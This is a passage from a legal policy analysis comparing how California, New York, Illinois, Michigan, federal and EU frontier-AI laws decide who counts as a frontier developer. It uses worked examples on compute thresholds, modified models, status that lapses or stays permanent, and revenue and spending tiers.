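| SB 315 (Illinois) | Unclear | No, unless it started the run as part of a joint plan | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Unclear | No, unless it started the run as part of a joint plan | Unclear |

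In California and New York, then, the likely result is a frontier model with no frontier developer. Nobody has to publish a transparency report when the second firm releases it, and nobody has to report a critical safety incident that involves it. (New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group acting in concert, which could join the two firms if they cooperated.)

The Illinois and federal wording could cover the second firm, but only under a reading that also covers the $14,000 modifier. A court can't apply a cumulative count to one and a personal count to the other without adding something to the text. The result for the two-firm run also applies to the example in the first section, in which one company did 9.6 × 10^25 of pretraining and another did 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

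The counting rule can also miss training when three firms are involved. It covers the original training run and later modifications that "the developer" applies. Suppose three unaffiliated firms train a model in turn with 5 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. If "the developer" means the third firm, the count may leave out the second firm's training and come to only 9 × 10^25, in which case the model wouldn't be a frontier model. All four texts have this wording, and changing "the developer applies" to "any person applies" would fix it.

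### The Illinois amendments

Illinois considered a rule on modifiers but removed it within three days. The bill began May with California's approach. Senate Amendment 1 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026), filed on May 11, replaced the whole bill and included the "has used, or intends to use" condition almost word for word.

Senate Amendment 2, filed on May 19, replaced the bill again. It swapped that condition for the present phrase about computing power and added two sentences on derivative models. If an unaffiliated person made a modified or derivative version of a frontier model, one sentence excluded the person who originally trained the model from the term "frontier developer." The other included the unaffiliated person if that person met the definition's requirements for the modified version.

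Senate Amendment 4, filed on May 21, only deleted the two sentences. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted all four amendments that day and passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The enrolled text, the version sent to the governor, contains neither sentence and does not restore the California condition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

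Neither Amendment 4 nor the press coverage explains the deletion. Moore (2026), writing for Capitol News Illinois on May 14, described months of closed-door negotiations and a framework backed by two of the largest AI companies. The pending text at that point was Amendment 1, which included California's condition. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that lawmakers wanted a "de facto" national standard and that industry lobbyists had urged them toward it.

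The drafters may have deleted these sentences to match California's and New York's laws, which have nothing like them, but that does not explain why they left out the condition those laws do have. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized", which is fair for the duties they impose but less so for this definition.

The sentences also had faults that may have persuaded someone to remove them. Read literally, the exclusion for original developers was far too broad. If a company trained a frontier model and published its parameters, it would stop being a frontier developer as soon as someone else made a modified copy. The drafters presumably meant that the company was not the developer of the modified copy, but they limited only the other sentence to "that modified or derivative version".

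The sentence on unaffiliated modifiers was circular. It covered a modifier who met the definition's requirements, but it was unclear how those requirements applied to modifiers, so deleting it changed little. Deleting the exclusion mattered more, because the Act now has no provision on whether a company is responsible for versions that strangers make. The company must report critical safety incidents that involve "its frontier models", and the Illinois attorney general or a court will have to decide whether those include a stranger's modified copy.

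The deletion is weak evidence of what the legislature intended, because it came with no stated reason. A developer might argue that the legislature considered the protection and rejected it, while a modifier might argue that the legislature thought the sentences unnecessary.

### SB 1047's separate line for fine-tuning

California had tried a numerical answer in 2024 with SB 1047. As analyzed that June in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

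A person who did either was a developer. A copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for the risks the bill addressed. Whoever made the $14,000 modification would have had no duties as a developer. Someone who used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the same model would have taken over responsibility for the new version.

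The fixed figure replaced a percentage. In the earlier version, a model stopped being a derivative when its fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is 5 × 10^25. To apply the fixed figure, a modifier needs to know only its own compute, not the original developer's.

The committee's staff thought the new threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations had a serious problem. It made the original developer guarantee that a model would stay safe through further training nearly a third as large as the original, and the staff doubted that this was possible. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. But OpenAI told customers that behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth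 of the reported training data.

The comparison shows that small amounts of fine-tuning change how a model behaves, but not that they give it dangerous abilities. Cases are harder when the model already has a dangerous ability and a little fine-tuning removes the refusals that kept users from reaching it. Any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary modifiers will miss those cases.

The committee responded by proposing that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could revise both compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Revisions would have to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, and would have to apply to the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harm. The 3 × 10^25 threshold would stay in place until the division revised it.

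The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could be liable for downstream uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing models. It argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm. The committee partly addressed this by requiring developers to be able to shut down a derivative only if they controlled it, but it did not move responsibility for lightly modified models to the people who modified them.

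The committee also closed a loophole that can arise in any rule on derivatives. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most requirements without specifying that another company had to own or operate them. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. Illinois's Amendment 2 avoided this loophole by referring to unaffiliated persons.

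SB 1047 first defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model, with exceptions for parties such as computing clusters. Staff asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill if it bought a cluster and used it to train its next model. The committee's version defined a developer as the person who "performs the initial training".

Later texts also focus on the person who trains, which leaves it unclear who that is when training is outsourced. If a retailer pays a contractor to run 1.5 × 10^26 operations on rented chips, the contractor has trained the model in the ordinary sense, but the retailer has arguably "used" the computing power, since it chose the project and paid for it. The EU AI Act is clearer because its definition of a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and puts it on the market under their own name.

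SB 1047 would not have caught the two-firm run, because its fine-tuning line applied only to models that were already covered.

### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

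Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, one third of which is about 1.27 × 10^25. A modifier that updated all 405 billion parameters would reach that figure after about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost nearly $18 million at the earlier price. For the base of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one third is 6.7 × 10^25, far more than the 10^22 FLOP the modifier uses.

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of a legal threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the cutoff is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 (the Commission's indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose), or about 3.3 × 10^22.

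| Compute of the original model (FLOP) | SB 1047, fixed line | SB 1047, earlier 25% rule | European one-third rule | SB 53, personal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 3 × 10^25, if the model is covered | Cannot be calculated | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 |

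The table shows how much compute someone must use to modify a model before they become responsible for the modified version. Proportional thresholds rise with the original model's training compute. Someone could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^27 FLOP without meeting the European criterion, although that is three times California's threshold for a frontier developer. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has the opposite weakness, since it is only 3% of that model's original compute and so covers relatively small modifications.

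The fallback can also, oddly, give a company a provider's duties because the original developer kept its training compute secret. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the model of 2 × 10^26. If it knows the original figure, it has used 2.5% of it and is not a provider. If the figure is secret and the company cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider. In practice, a company modifying an open-weight model can see the parameter count and can often find the number of training tokens, so it can estimate the compute with the usual formula.

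The California staff's objection also applies to the one-third rule, since the proportion is nearly the same. Pistillo and Villalobos published before the Commission's guidelines and so were not responding to them, but the scaling law they used for their 15% proposal also suggests that a third is generous. Under that law, increasing compute by a third multiplies prediction error by 1.333^(−0.15), or 0.958. This is a reduction of about 4.2%, roughly twice the 2% behind their own figure.

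The Commission argued for the higher figure on the grounds that most modifications do not justify treating the modifier as a new provider. It expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first, and more to meet it as companies used more compute to modify models. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. A modifier that becomes a provider has documentation and copyright duties only for its own changes and the data used to make them.

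Europe handles the two-firm run better than the American texts do, and only partly because its threshold is lower. If each firm's compute is scaled down to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the first firm's model is below the 10^25 threshold. The second firm has added as much compute as the original run used, three times what the criterion requires, so it is the provider of the new version. The AI Act then applies its threshold to the cumulative compute used to train that model, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and presumes systemic risk.

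The scheme works because it uses a share of the compute to decide who is responsible and the total compute to decide how heavy the duties are. The American definitions use 10^26 operations for both. A state could copy the method by covering anyone whose further training produces a frontier model and uses more than a third as much compute as the model's earlier training. This rule would not cover someone who spends $14,000 modifying a model, but it would cover the second of two firms that each put 9 × 10^25 operations into training the same model.

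Such a rule would still miss some models. A firm could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 30%, for a total of 1.17 × 10^26, without becoming its developer. Two more unaffiliated firms could then each add 30% in turn, bringing the total to about 1.98 × 10^26, and the model would still have no frontier developer. A lower share would narrow this gap but cover more modifiers, so the choice depends on how many small firms a legislature is willing to cover to narrow it.

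## Whether having once trained a frontier model is enough

If a company trains one frontier model and never trains another, whether it keeps its legal status depends mainly on the law's verb tense. California's SB 53 (as Counsel Stack publishes it), New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act all cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model, with no end date, while Illinois's law covers a person who "trains" one.

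### "Has trained" and "trains"

Under "has trained", a company remains a frontier developer permanently, even if it dismisses its researchers and goes into another business. The wording also covers training completed before the law took effect, so a company that finished its only large run in October 2025 became a frontier developer on January 1, 2026, SB 53's effective date.

The Illinois verb is harder to interpret. It might describe what a company is currently doing, so that the company loses its status when the training run ends. It might describe a line of business, as in "a person who sells cars", which would include a company that is between runs. Or the drafters may have used the present tense loosely and meant the same thing as California's law.

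Two rules of interpretation count against the loose reading. Illinois's general statute on interpreting its laws provides that words in the present tense include the future, and it doesn't mention the past. In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred from a similar federal rule that the present tense generally excludes the past. It held that a law punishing unregistered sex offenders who travel between states did not apply to travel before the law took effect. The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, so a developer whose only frontier run ended in 2025 would cite *Carr*, though Illinois courts don't have to follow it.

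But the idea that a developer's status ends with the training run doesn't fit the rest of the Act. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which normally happens after training. A large frontier developer must keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. If status ended with training, a company could finish training and then release the model without a report. A court would probably hold that a developer keeps its status at least while it offers a model that it trained under the Act. It is still unclear whether the Act covers a company that stopped training frontier models before 2027.

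### One company from 2025 to 2030

A hypothetical company has $800 million in revenue every year. In 2025 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it. It sells the model through 2027, uses it only internally in 2028, and deletes every copy it controls at the start of 2029. Every other model it trains uses less than 10^24 FLOP.

| Year | The 2025 model | California | New York | Illinois, if past training counts |
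|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Trained and released | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| 2026 | On sale | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports, staff protections | Not in force | Not in force |
| 2027 | On sale | As in 2026 | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports, disclosure statement, share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement and fee, internal-use summaries, incident reports, staff protections |
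| 2028 | Internal use only | As in 2026 | As in 2027 | As in 2027, plus the framework and a yearly audit |
| 2029 and 2030 | Deleted | Framework, staff protections, reports of any incident with a surviving copy | Framework, reports of any incident with a surviving copy, perhaps the cost share | Framework, yearly audit, staff protections, reports of any incident with a surviving copy, perhaps the fee |

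If past training does not count in Illinois, the company has no duties there in any of these years. If it does count, the first audit would come after the company had taken its only frontier model off the market, because the state's requirements for frameworks and audits have a later start date (summarized by Davis Wright Tremaine).

The company owes no transparency report on the original model, because it released that model before any of these laws took effect. If it released a substantially modified version in 2027, California and New York would require a report on that version. The Illinois Act would also cover the company much more clearly, because the company would be training a frontier model again and its own total compute on that model would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

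By 2029 many of the duties have nothing to apply to, because the company neither uses nor releases a frontier model. Incident reporting could still matter if a thief had copied the model in 2028 and used the copy to injure people in 2030, since the incident would involve one of the company's frontier models. California's staff protections would also continue, so the company could not punish a safety employee who disclosed a danger from that copy.

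The framework duty makes less sense once a developer has no frontier models left. New York requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework that applies to its frontier models and to review it each year, with no exception for a developer in this position. On the broad reading of "trains", Illinois would also require an outside auditor to check compliance every year.

The company might also have to keep paying towards the cost of regulation. New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the filing duty ends when the company deletes the model. But a separate provision divides the state's administrative costs among all large frontier developers, without limiting the charge to those that are developing, deploying or operating a model. The Illinois General Assembly used similar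 wording for its fee. If a state's costs were $6 million a year and six developers shared them equally, this company would owe $1 million for a year in which it had no frontier model.

Status under the FRONTIER Act is equally permanent, but the Act's large tier also depends on recent AI spending, so a company that trains only small models would probably drop out of that tier within a few years. If the company spent enough on other AI work to stay in the tier, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require a yearly audit of a framework that covered no models.

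In California, a company with $80 million in revenue would have only the light tier's duties and no framework to maintain. Permanent status therefore mostly burdens companies with high revenue, including those that earn it outside AI. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model in 2025 and then gave up AI would still count as a large frontier developer in 2040.

### Runs that have only begun

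All four American texts also cover a person who has started to train a frontier model. But a frontier model, by definition, "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. No such model exists when a run begins, so on a literal reading nobody can have started to train one.

The 25,000 chips in the first section's example would reach 10^26 operations after about 116 days and finish a run of 1.2 × 10^26 after about 139. Read literally, the words about starting to train would apply only to the last 23 days of the run.

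The words "intends to use" in the California and New York definitions largely fix this. They would have no purpose if the developer had to pass 10^26 operations first, so a court can treat the planned model as the frontier model when deciding who is a frontier developer.

The repair is incomplete because "intends to use" does not appear in the definition of a frontier model. Suppose a thief copies the unfinished model on day 60, when training has used about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and uses the copy to injure someone. The company is already a frontier developer, but it can argue that it has no incident to report because the stolen model was not yet a frontier model. California's staff protections cover the company's safety employees whether or not the model counts as a frontier model.

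Illinois and the FRONTIER Act lack those words, so a regulator would have to argue that the legislature must have meant to cover planned runs, because the words about starting to train would otherwise have very little effect. That argument is reasonable, but a drafter could make it unnecessary by defining a frontier model as one that a developer has trained, or plans to train, with more than 10^26 operations.

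As first introduced in the New York State Legislature, the RAISE Act had a more explicit rule. It applied to anyone who set out to train a frontier model that "if completed as planned" would make them a large developer. Before training began, they had to write a safety protocol, publish it and send a copy to the attorney general. The protocol could leave out the testing procedures, since there was no model to test yet. The legislature dropped this clause before it passed the bill in June 2025, and coverage before a model is finished returned only with the 2026 amendments.

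The EU AI Act also takes plans into account, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will.

### Runs that stop early

Developers stop training runs for many reasons, such as instability, lack of money or the appearance of a better method. For example, a company might plan a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and abandon it at 3 × 10^25, after about 35 days.

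In California and New York, the company was a frontier developer during those 35 days. After that, it has used less than 10^26 FLOP and no longer intends to use more, so it no longer meets the second half of the definition and its status ends. The statute uses "intends" next to a past-tense verb, so the better reading is that present intention counts, though a regulator might argue that what counts is the company's intention when it started. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the company was never a frontier developer if the literal reading is correct. If planned runs count there, the company might keep its federal status for a model that never existed, because the federal text has nothing like "intends" to end it.

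If the company instead stops at 1.1 × 10^26, it has passed the threshold, so under "has trained, or initiated the training of" it is permanently a frontier developer, even if the run failed and the model can barely write a sentence. An exception for models that a developer deletes without using or releasing them would fix this, although the developer would need records to show that it qualified.

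A paused run is harder to classify than an abandoned one. The company might stop at 9.5 × 10^25, release the model and say it has no plans to continue. If it privately means to resume, it is still a frontier developer, but the released model is below the threshold and needs no transparency report. Investigators could look for evidence of the company's plans in its chip contracts, budgets and training settings. Developers usually schedule how fast a model learns over a planned number of training steps, so the schedule shows how long they expected the run to last.

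### New York's lifetime spending test

The first RAISE bill used accumulated spending to decide who was a large developer. To qualify, a person had to have trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The bill set no time limit for either figure, so spending from 2025 would still count in 2045 and the total could never fall.

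An ordinary frontier model under that bill already had to cost more than $100 million, so training one met both tests at once. The two tests therefore had separate effects only on developers of distilled models, which the bill also treated as frontier models. A company that made two distilled models a year at $9 million each would have spent $99 million after eleven of them. The twelfth, at the end of the sixth year, would have brought the total to $108 million and made the company a large developer permanently.

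Lifetime spending also determined the penalties. The attorney general could seek up to 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones. At the earlier price, the model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $278 million, so the maximum penalties would have been about $13.9 million and $41.7 million. Large developers had to send the state an updated total every year, so regulators would have had a running record of the figure that determined their status.

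As passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the $100 million lifetime total. It moved the $5 million minimum into the definition of a distilled frontier model and replaced the percentage penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It also counted only a model's "final training run" toward compute cost, so a company that abandoned a run at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, after spending about $42 million, would not have had to count that money.

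Under a lifetime total, a company's duties depend partly on when it trained its models. The bill priced compute at the market rates in effect when training started. If prices halved by 2028, a new run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $83 million, too little to make the model a frontier model under the bill. Its developer would have no duties, while a company that trained a smaller model of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, for about $153 million, would still be a large developer.

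In December, DLA Piper (2025) still described the RAISE Act as using the $100 million aggregate test. The March 2026 amendments replaced that test before it took effect with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer can now leave the heavier tier when its revenue falls, but it remains a frontier developer.

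### Michigan's twelve-month alternative

Under a pending Michigan bill, a company could stop counting as a large developer if its spending fell. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets two spending conditions and no threshold in FLOP. A large developer must at some time have developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute, and must have developed one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of compute in total "within the immediately preceding 12 months". LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) showed the bill in a House committee in March 2026.

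If the company in the timeline had finished its $278 million model in October 2025, it would have stopped being a large developer in October 2026. At the same price per FLOP, a model of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the company would need to train 72 of them in a year to qualify again.

The lookback period runs from when a model is developed, even if the developer still sells it. Suppose a company finishes a $300 million model in January 2027 and its next one in July 2028. Between January and July 2028 it would not count as a large developer, although it would still be selling the first model to the public. The bill would not require it to have a safety protocol, undergo a yearly audit or issue the transparency reports that large developers must produce at least every 90 days.

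Timing also determines whether smaller projects count. Two $60 million models finished 11 months apart would make their developer a large developer for about a month, but it would never qualify if it finished them 13 months apart. The bill does not define when a model has been "developed", so a company could dispute the month in which it finished one. Because the definition covers only completed development, a first-time developer would have no duties during its first training run.

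### Procedures for ending status

None of the American laws lets a frontier developer apply to lose that status. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^27 FLOP, a company whose only frontier model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer meet the definition. The change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising later, so the company would still be liable for earlier violations.

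The bill is less carefully drafted for companies that leave the large-developer tier and return. A developer has 90 days to publish a framework after it "first qualifies" as large. A company that dropped out of the tier in 2029 and came back in 2032 would not be qualifying for the first time, so on a literal reading it would need a framework immediately.

The EU has a formal procedure for challenging a systemic-risk classification, partly because the AI Act applies that classification to individual models. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission of a model. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. The developer can request a reassessment six months after designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation,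 the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

However, the right to reassessment as worded covers only models that the Commission designated. It does not mention the more common case of models that developers notified to the Commission for passing 10^25 FLOP. The developer of an ageing notified model can withdraw it from the European market but has no express right to a second decision on whether the model still poses systemic risk.

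In September 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a simpler way for companies to stop reporting, in a rule to carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies developing powerful models would have reported to the department every quarter on that quarter's activities and those planned for the next six months. According to the preamble in the Federal Register (2024), a company that no longer met the criteria for reporting would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed.

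If a company's last reportable activity had been in the final quarter of 2025, its seven affirmations would have covered the first quarter of 2026 through the third quarter of 2027. A company that abandoned a planned run could have ended its reporting duty the same way, after reporting the change. The seven quarters would have given the government time to notice a company that had only paused, while requiring a short filing from the company every three months. It is unclear from the preamble whether the seven reports had to be consecutive, and so whether a new development would have restarted the count.

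The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not finalized in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order two months later.

### Permanent or expiring status

The best argument for permanent status is that a company cannot escape it by waiting or reorganizing. Under Michigan's rule, a company can shed its duties by finishing its second model two months later. Few leading developers would delay a model only to avoid an audit, because their competitors release new models every few months. Companies with slower schedules would be more tempted, since a short delay might not hurt them.

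American banking law keeps some companies under supervision after they stop owning a bank. Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) that had at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and had taken public capital during the financial crisis. If such a company gives up its bank, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as a nonbank financial company. Without this rule, an investment firm that became a bank holding company to get help in 2008 could have later sold its bank and escaped supervision.

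Section 117 also allows an appeal to a council of financial regulators. Zions Bancorporation, a regional banking group, won its appeal in 2018 when it merged its holding company into its bank, which kept its own federal regulator. Frontier AI laws that make status permanent have no equivalent appeal for a company that has really left the field.

Permanent status is also easier to prove. An enforcer needs evidence of only one run above 10^26 FLOP, and it is no defense that the company has since stopped training large models. An expiry rule requires evidence about the present, including whether the company still has a copy of the model on a backup server. This advantage fades with time, though, because the American definitions do not require developers to keep records of their compute, and by 2040 neither side may be able to show how much a run from 2025 used.

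The arguments for expiry are fairness and better use of regulators' attention. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continues, matching a 2025 model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP will take only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 2030. A start-up could do that for about $1.5 million at the earlier price and have no duties. Without expiry, the company that trained the original would still count as a frontier developer, even though its model would be far from the frontier.

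The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a designation can expire without rewarding short pauses. The Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end a platform's designation if its user numbers stay below that figure for an uninterrupted year, and the extra duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the platform.

Drafters can't copy that rule directly, because training is an event and a user count is a continuing measurement. A developer is below 10^26 FLOP on every day that it isn't running a large job, even while millions of people use the model it has already trained. The year should therefore start only when the developer has stopped training, offering and using frontier models and has deleted the copies it controls. To escape its duties, the developer would then have to give up the model, a much greater sacrifice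 than rescheduling a run.

That solution works less well for open-weight models, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, others can keep using it long after the developer deletes its own copies. Incident reporting should last longer for these models, since the original developer may know more than anyone else about how they work.

California's approach is already close to a sensible compromise, because most of its duties depend on the developer having a frontier model to release, use or lose control of. Permanent status does little harm in those cases, and it preserves staff protections for people who disclose old problems. But the framework, the yearly audits and the shares of state costs continue even when there is no model left. A legislature could limit those three to developers that still train, offer, use or hold a frontier model, and leave "has trained" in the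 definition.

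## Measuring revenue and spending over past periods

A company that has trained a frontier model may be a frontier developer permanently, but whether it has the heavier duties can change from year to year because they depend on recent revenue or spending. The main texts differ in which figure they measure, what period they cover, and whether a developer must meet one test or two.

### The preceding calendar year

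SB 53 puts a frontier developer in the large tier if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Lawmakers raised the figure from $100 million to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have much the same test.

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $520 million in 2027, $480 million in 2028 and $510 million in 2029. It counts as large throughout 2028 because of its 2027 revenue. It moves to the light tier on January 1, 2029, and becomes large again a year later.

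During 2029 the company has no duty to follow the framework it published in 2028, even though its models have not become safer. If it releases a new frontier model that year, its transparency report can leave out the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. A company that expected its 2028 revenue to fall below the threshold could delay a December release until January to avoid publishing those summaries.

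A legislature could prevent this by ending large status only after two consecutive years at or below $500 million. The company would then stay large from 2028 through 2030.

The test also responds slowly to growth. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 stays in the light tier until the end of 2028, even though its models may first reach millions of users during that year. But companies already close their books once a year, so the test takes little extra work to apply and is easy for a regulator to check.

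### Thirty-six months, checked every month

The federal FRONTIER Act measures revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over that period. That averages about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending a year.

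Suppose a laboratory opens in January 2026 and trains a frontier model. It spends $400 million on AI development in 2026, $500 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. Its revenue in those years is zero, $20 million and $60 million. If spending and revenue are spread evenly over each year, the totals in 2028 are as follows.

| Date of the check | AI spending, preceding 36 months | Revenue, preceding 36 months | Large under the federal bill? |
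|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | $0.90 billion | $20 million | No |
| March 1, 2028 | $1.00 billion | $30 million | No |
| July 1, 2028 | $1.20 billion | $50 million | No |
| August 1, 2028 | $1.25 billion | $55 million | Yes |

The laboratory meets the spending test in March, because "not less than" $1 billion includes exactly $1 billion. In July its revenue is exactly $50 million, which isn't "in excess of" that amount, so it doesn't enter the tier until August 1. It stays far below the state threshold of $500 million throughout.

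Leaving the federal tier takes much longer. If the laboratory stops all AI spending at the end of 2028 but keeps its customers, its 36-month total is still $1.1 billion on January 1, 2030. The total first falls below $1 billion at the check on April 1, 2030, 15 months after the spending stopped.

A rolling period also reduces what a company can gain by delaying a sale. Under a calendar-year test, a company that expects revenue of $505 million can move a $10 million sale from December to January and avoid a whole year in the large tier. Moving a sale by one month under the federal test usually delays a change of tier by only one month. But a company near a threshold needs reliable monthly figures, and it may not have finished its July accounts by August 1.

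### Leaving the tier and coming back

The bill's deadlines allow for that delay the first time a developer qualifies as large. The developer has 90 days after it "first qualifies" to publish its framework, retain an auditor and register with the Commerce Department, or until one year after enactment if that is later. If the bill had been law for at least a year, the laboratory in the example would have until October 30, 2028.

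Under a literal reading of "first qualifies," a returning developer does not get a second 90 days. Suppose the laboratory, which left in April 2030, resumes spending in January 2031 at $100 million a month. Its 36-month total reaches $1 billion again on September 1, 2031. It would need a framework and a current registration that day.

Operating a frontier model without registration carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. A missing framework could cost up to $1 million a day, so if the laboratory took another 90 days to write one, it could owe as much as $90 million. It could republish its old framework quickly, but an audit takes longer, and the text is unclear about when the next yearly audit would be due.

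A court might read "first qualifies" as applying each time a developer enters the tier, but drafters could avoid the ambiguity by writing "becomes, or again becomes, a large frontier developer". The same change would help at the top tier, where a very large developer has at least 90 days to retain a licensed independent verification organization after it first qualifies.

### Requiring both revenue and spending

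The top tier requires more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months. A laboratory that spends $4 billion of its investors' money a year for three years passes the spending test with $12 billion. If it has sold nothing, it fails both tiers' revenue tests and has only the light duties.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a loophole for research-stage companies. He recommends classifying a developer as very large if it meets either test.

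That would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover companies that do very little AI work. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual revenue has $60 billion over 36 months. If it had trained one frontier model, a licensed organization would have to assess its safeguards at least every six months. King proposes the change only for the top tier. In the large tier, an "either" test would apply to almost any frontier developer with paying customers, since $50 million over three years is so little.

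Deleting the revenue tests would be a better fix. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a yearly audit even if it has no sales, so the revenue test protects few companies that need protection. The spending test alone excludes the supermarket chain.

The large tier might accidentally include some laboratories that have no sales, because the bill does not define gross revenue. If the term includes interest, a laboratory with $10 billion in the bank at 4% would earn about $33 million a month and pass the $50 million test within two months. Interest alone could not realistically bring it to the top tier's $5 billion.

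### From the June draft to the July bill

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act tested companies' revenue but not their spending. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company that had trained a frontier model became a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $50 million in the prior calendar year. If that revenue exceeded $500 million, the company became a large frontier developer.

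The June draft's $500 million test followed the state laws, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that its $50 million minimum did not. Under those laws, a frontier developer with no revenue still has the lighter duties, while the June draft would not have counted it as a frontier developer.

The July bill removed that minimum from the definition of a frontier developer and reused the $50 million figure for the large tier, measured over 36 months instead of one year. It also added the spending tests and the very large tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that these changes increased the number of developer categories from two to three.

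These changes made the rules stricter for some companies and looser for others. In August 2028, the June draft would not have covered the laboratory in the worked example, because its 2027 revenue was only $20 million. The July bill requires it to have a framework and a yearly audit.

A company with $600 million of revenue and $800 million of AI spending every year faces lighter requirements under the July bill than under the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that large developers would have had to retain a licensed organization to check both their compliance with their framework and the framework's adequacy. Over 36 months, the company has $1.8 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of AI spending, well below the July bill's top tier, so it needs only an audit of its compliance.

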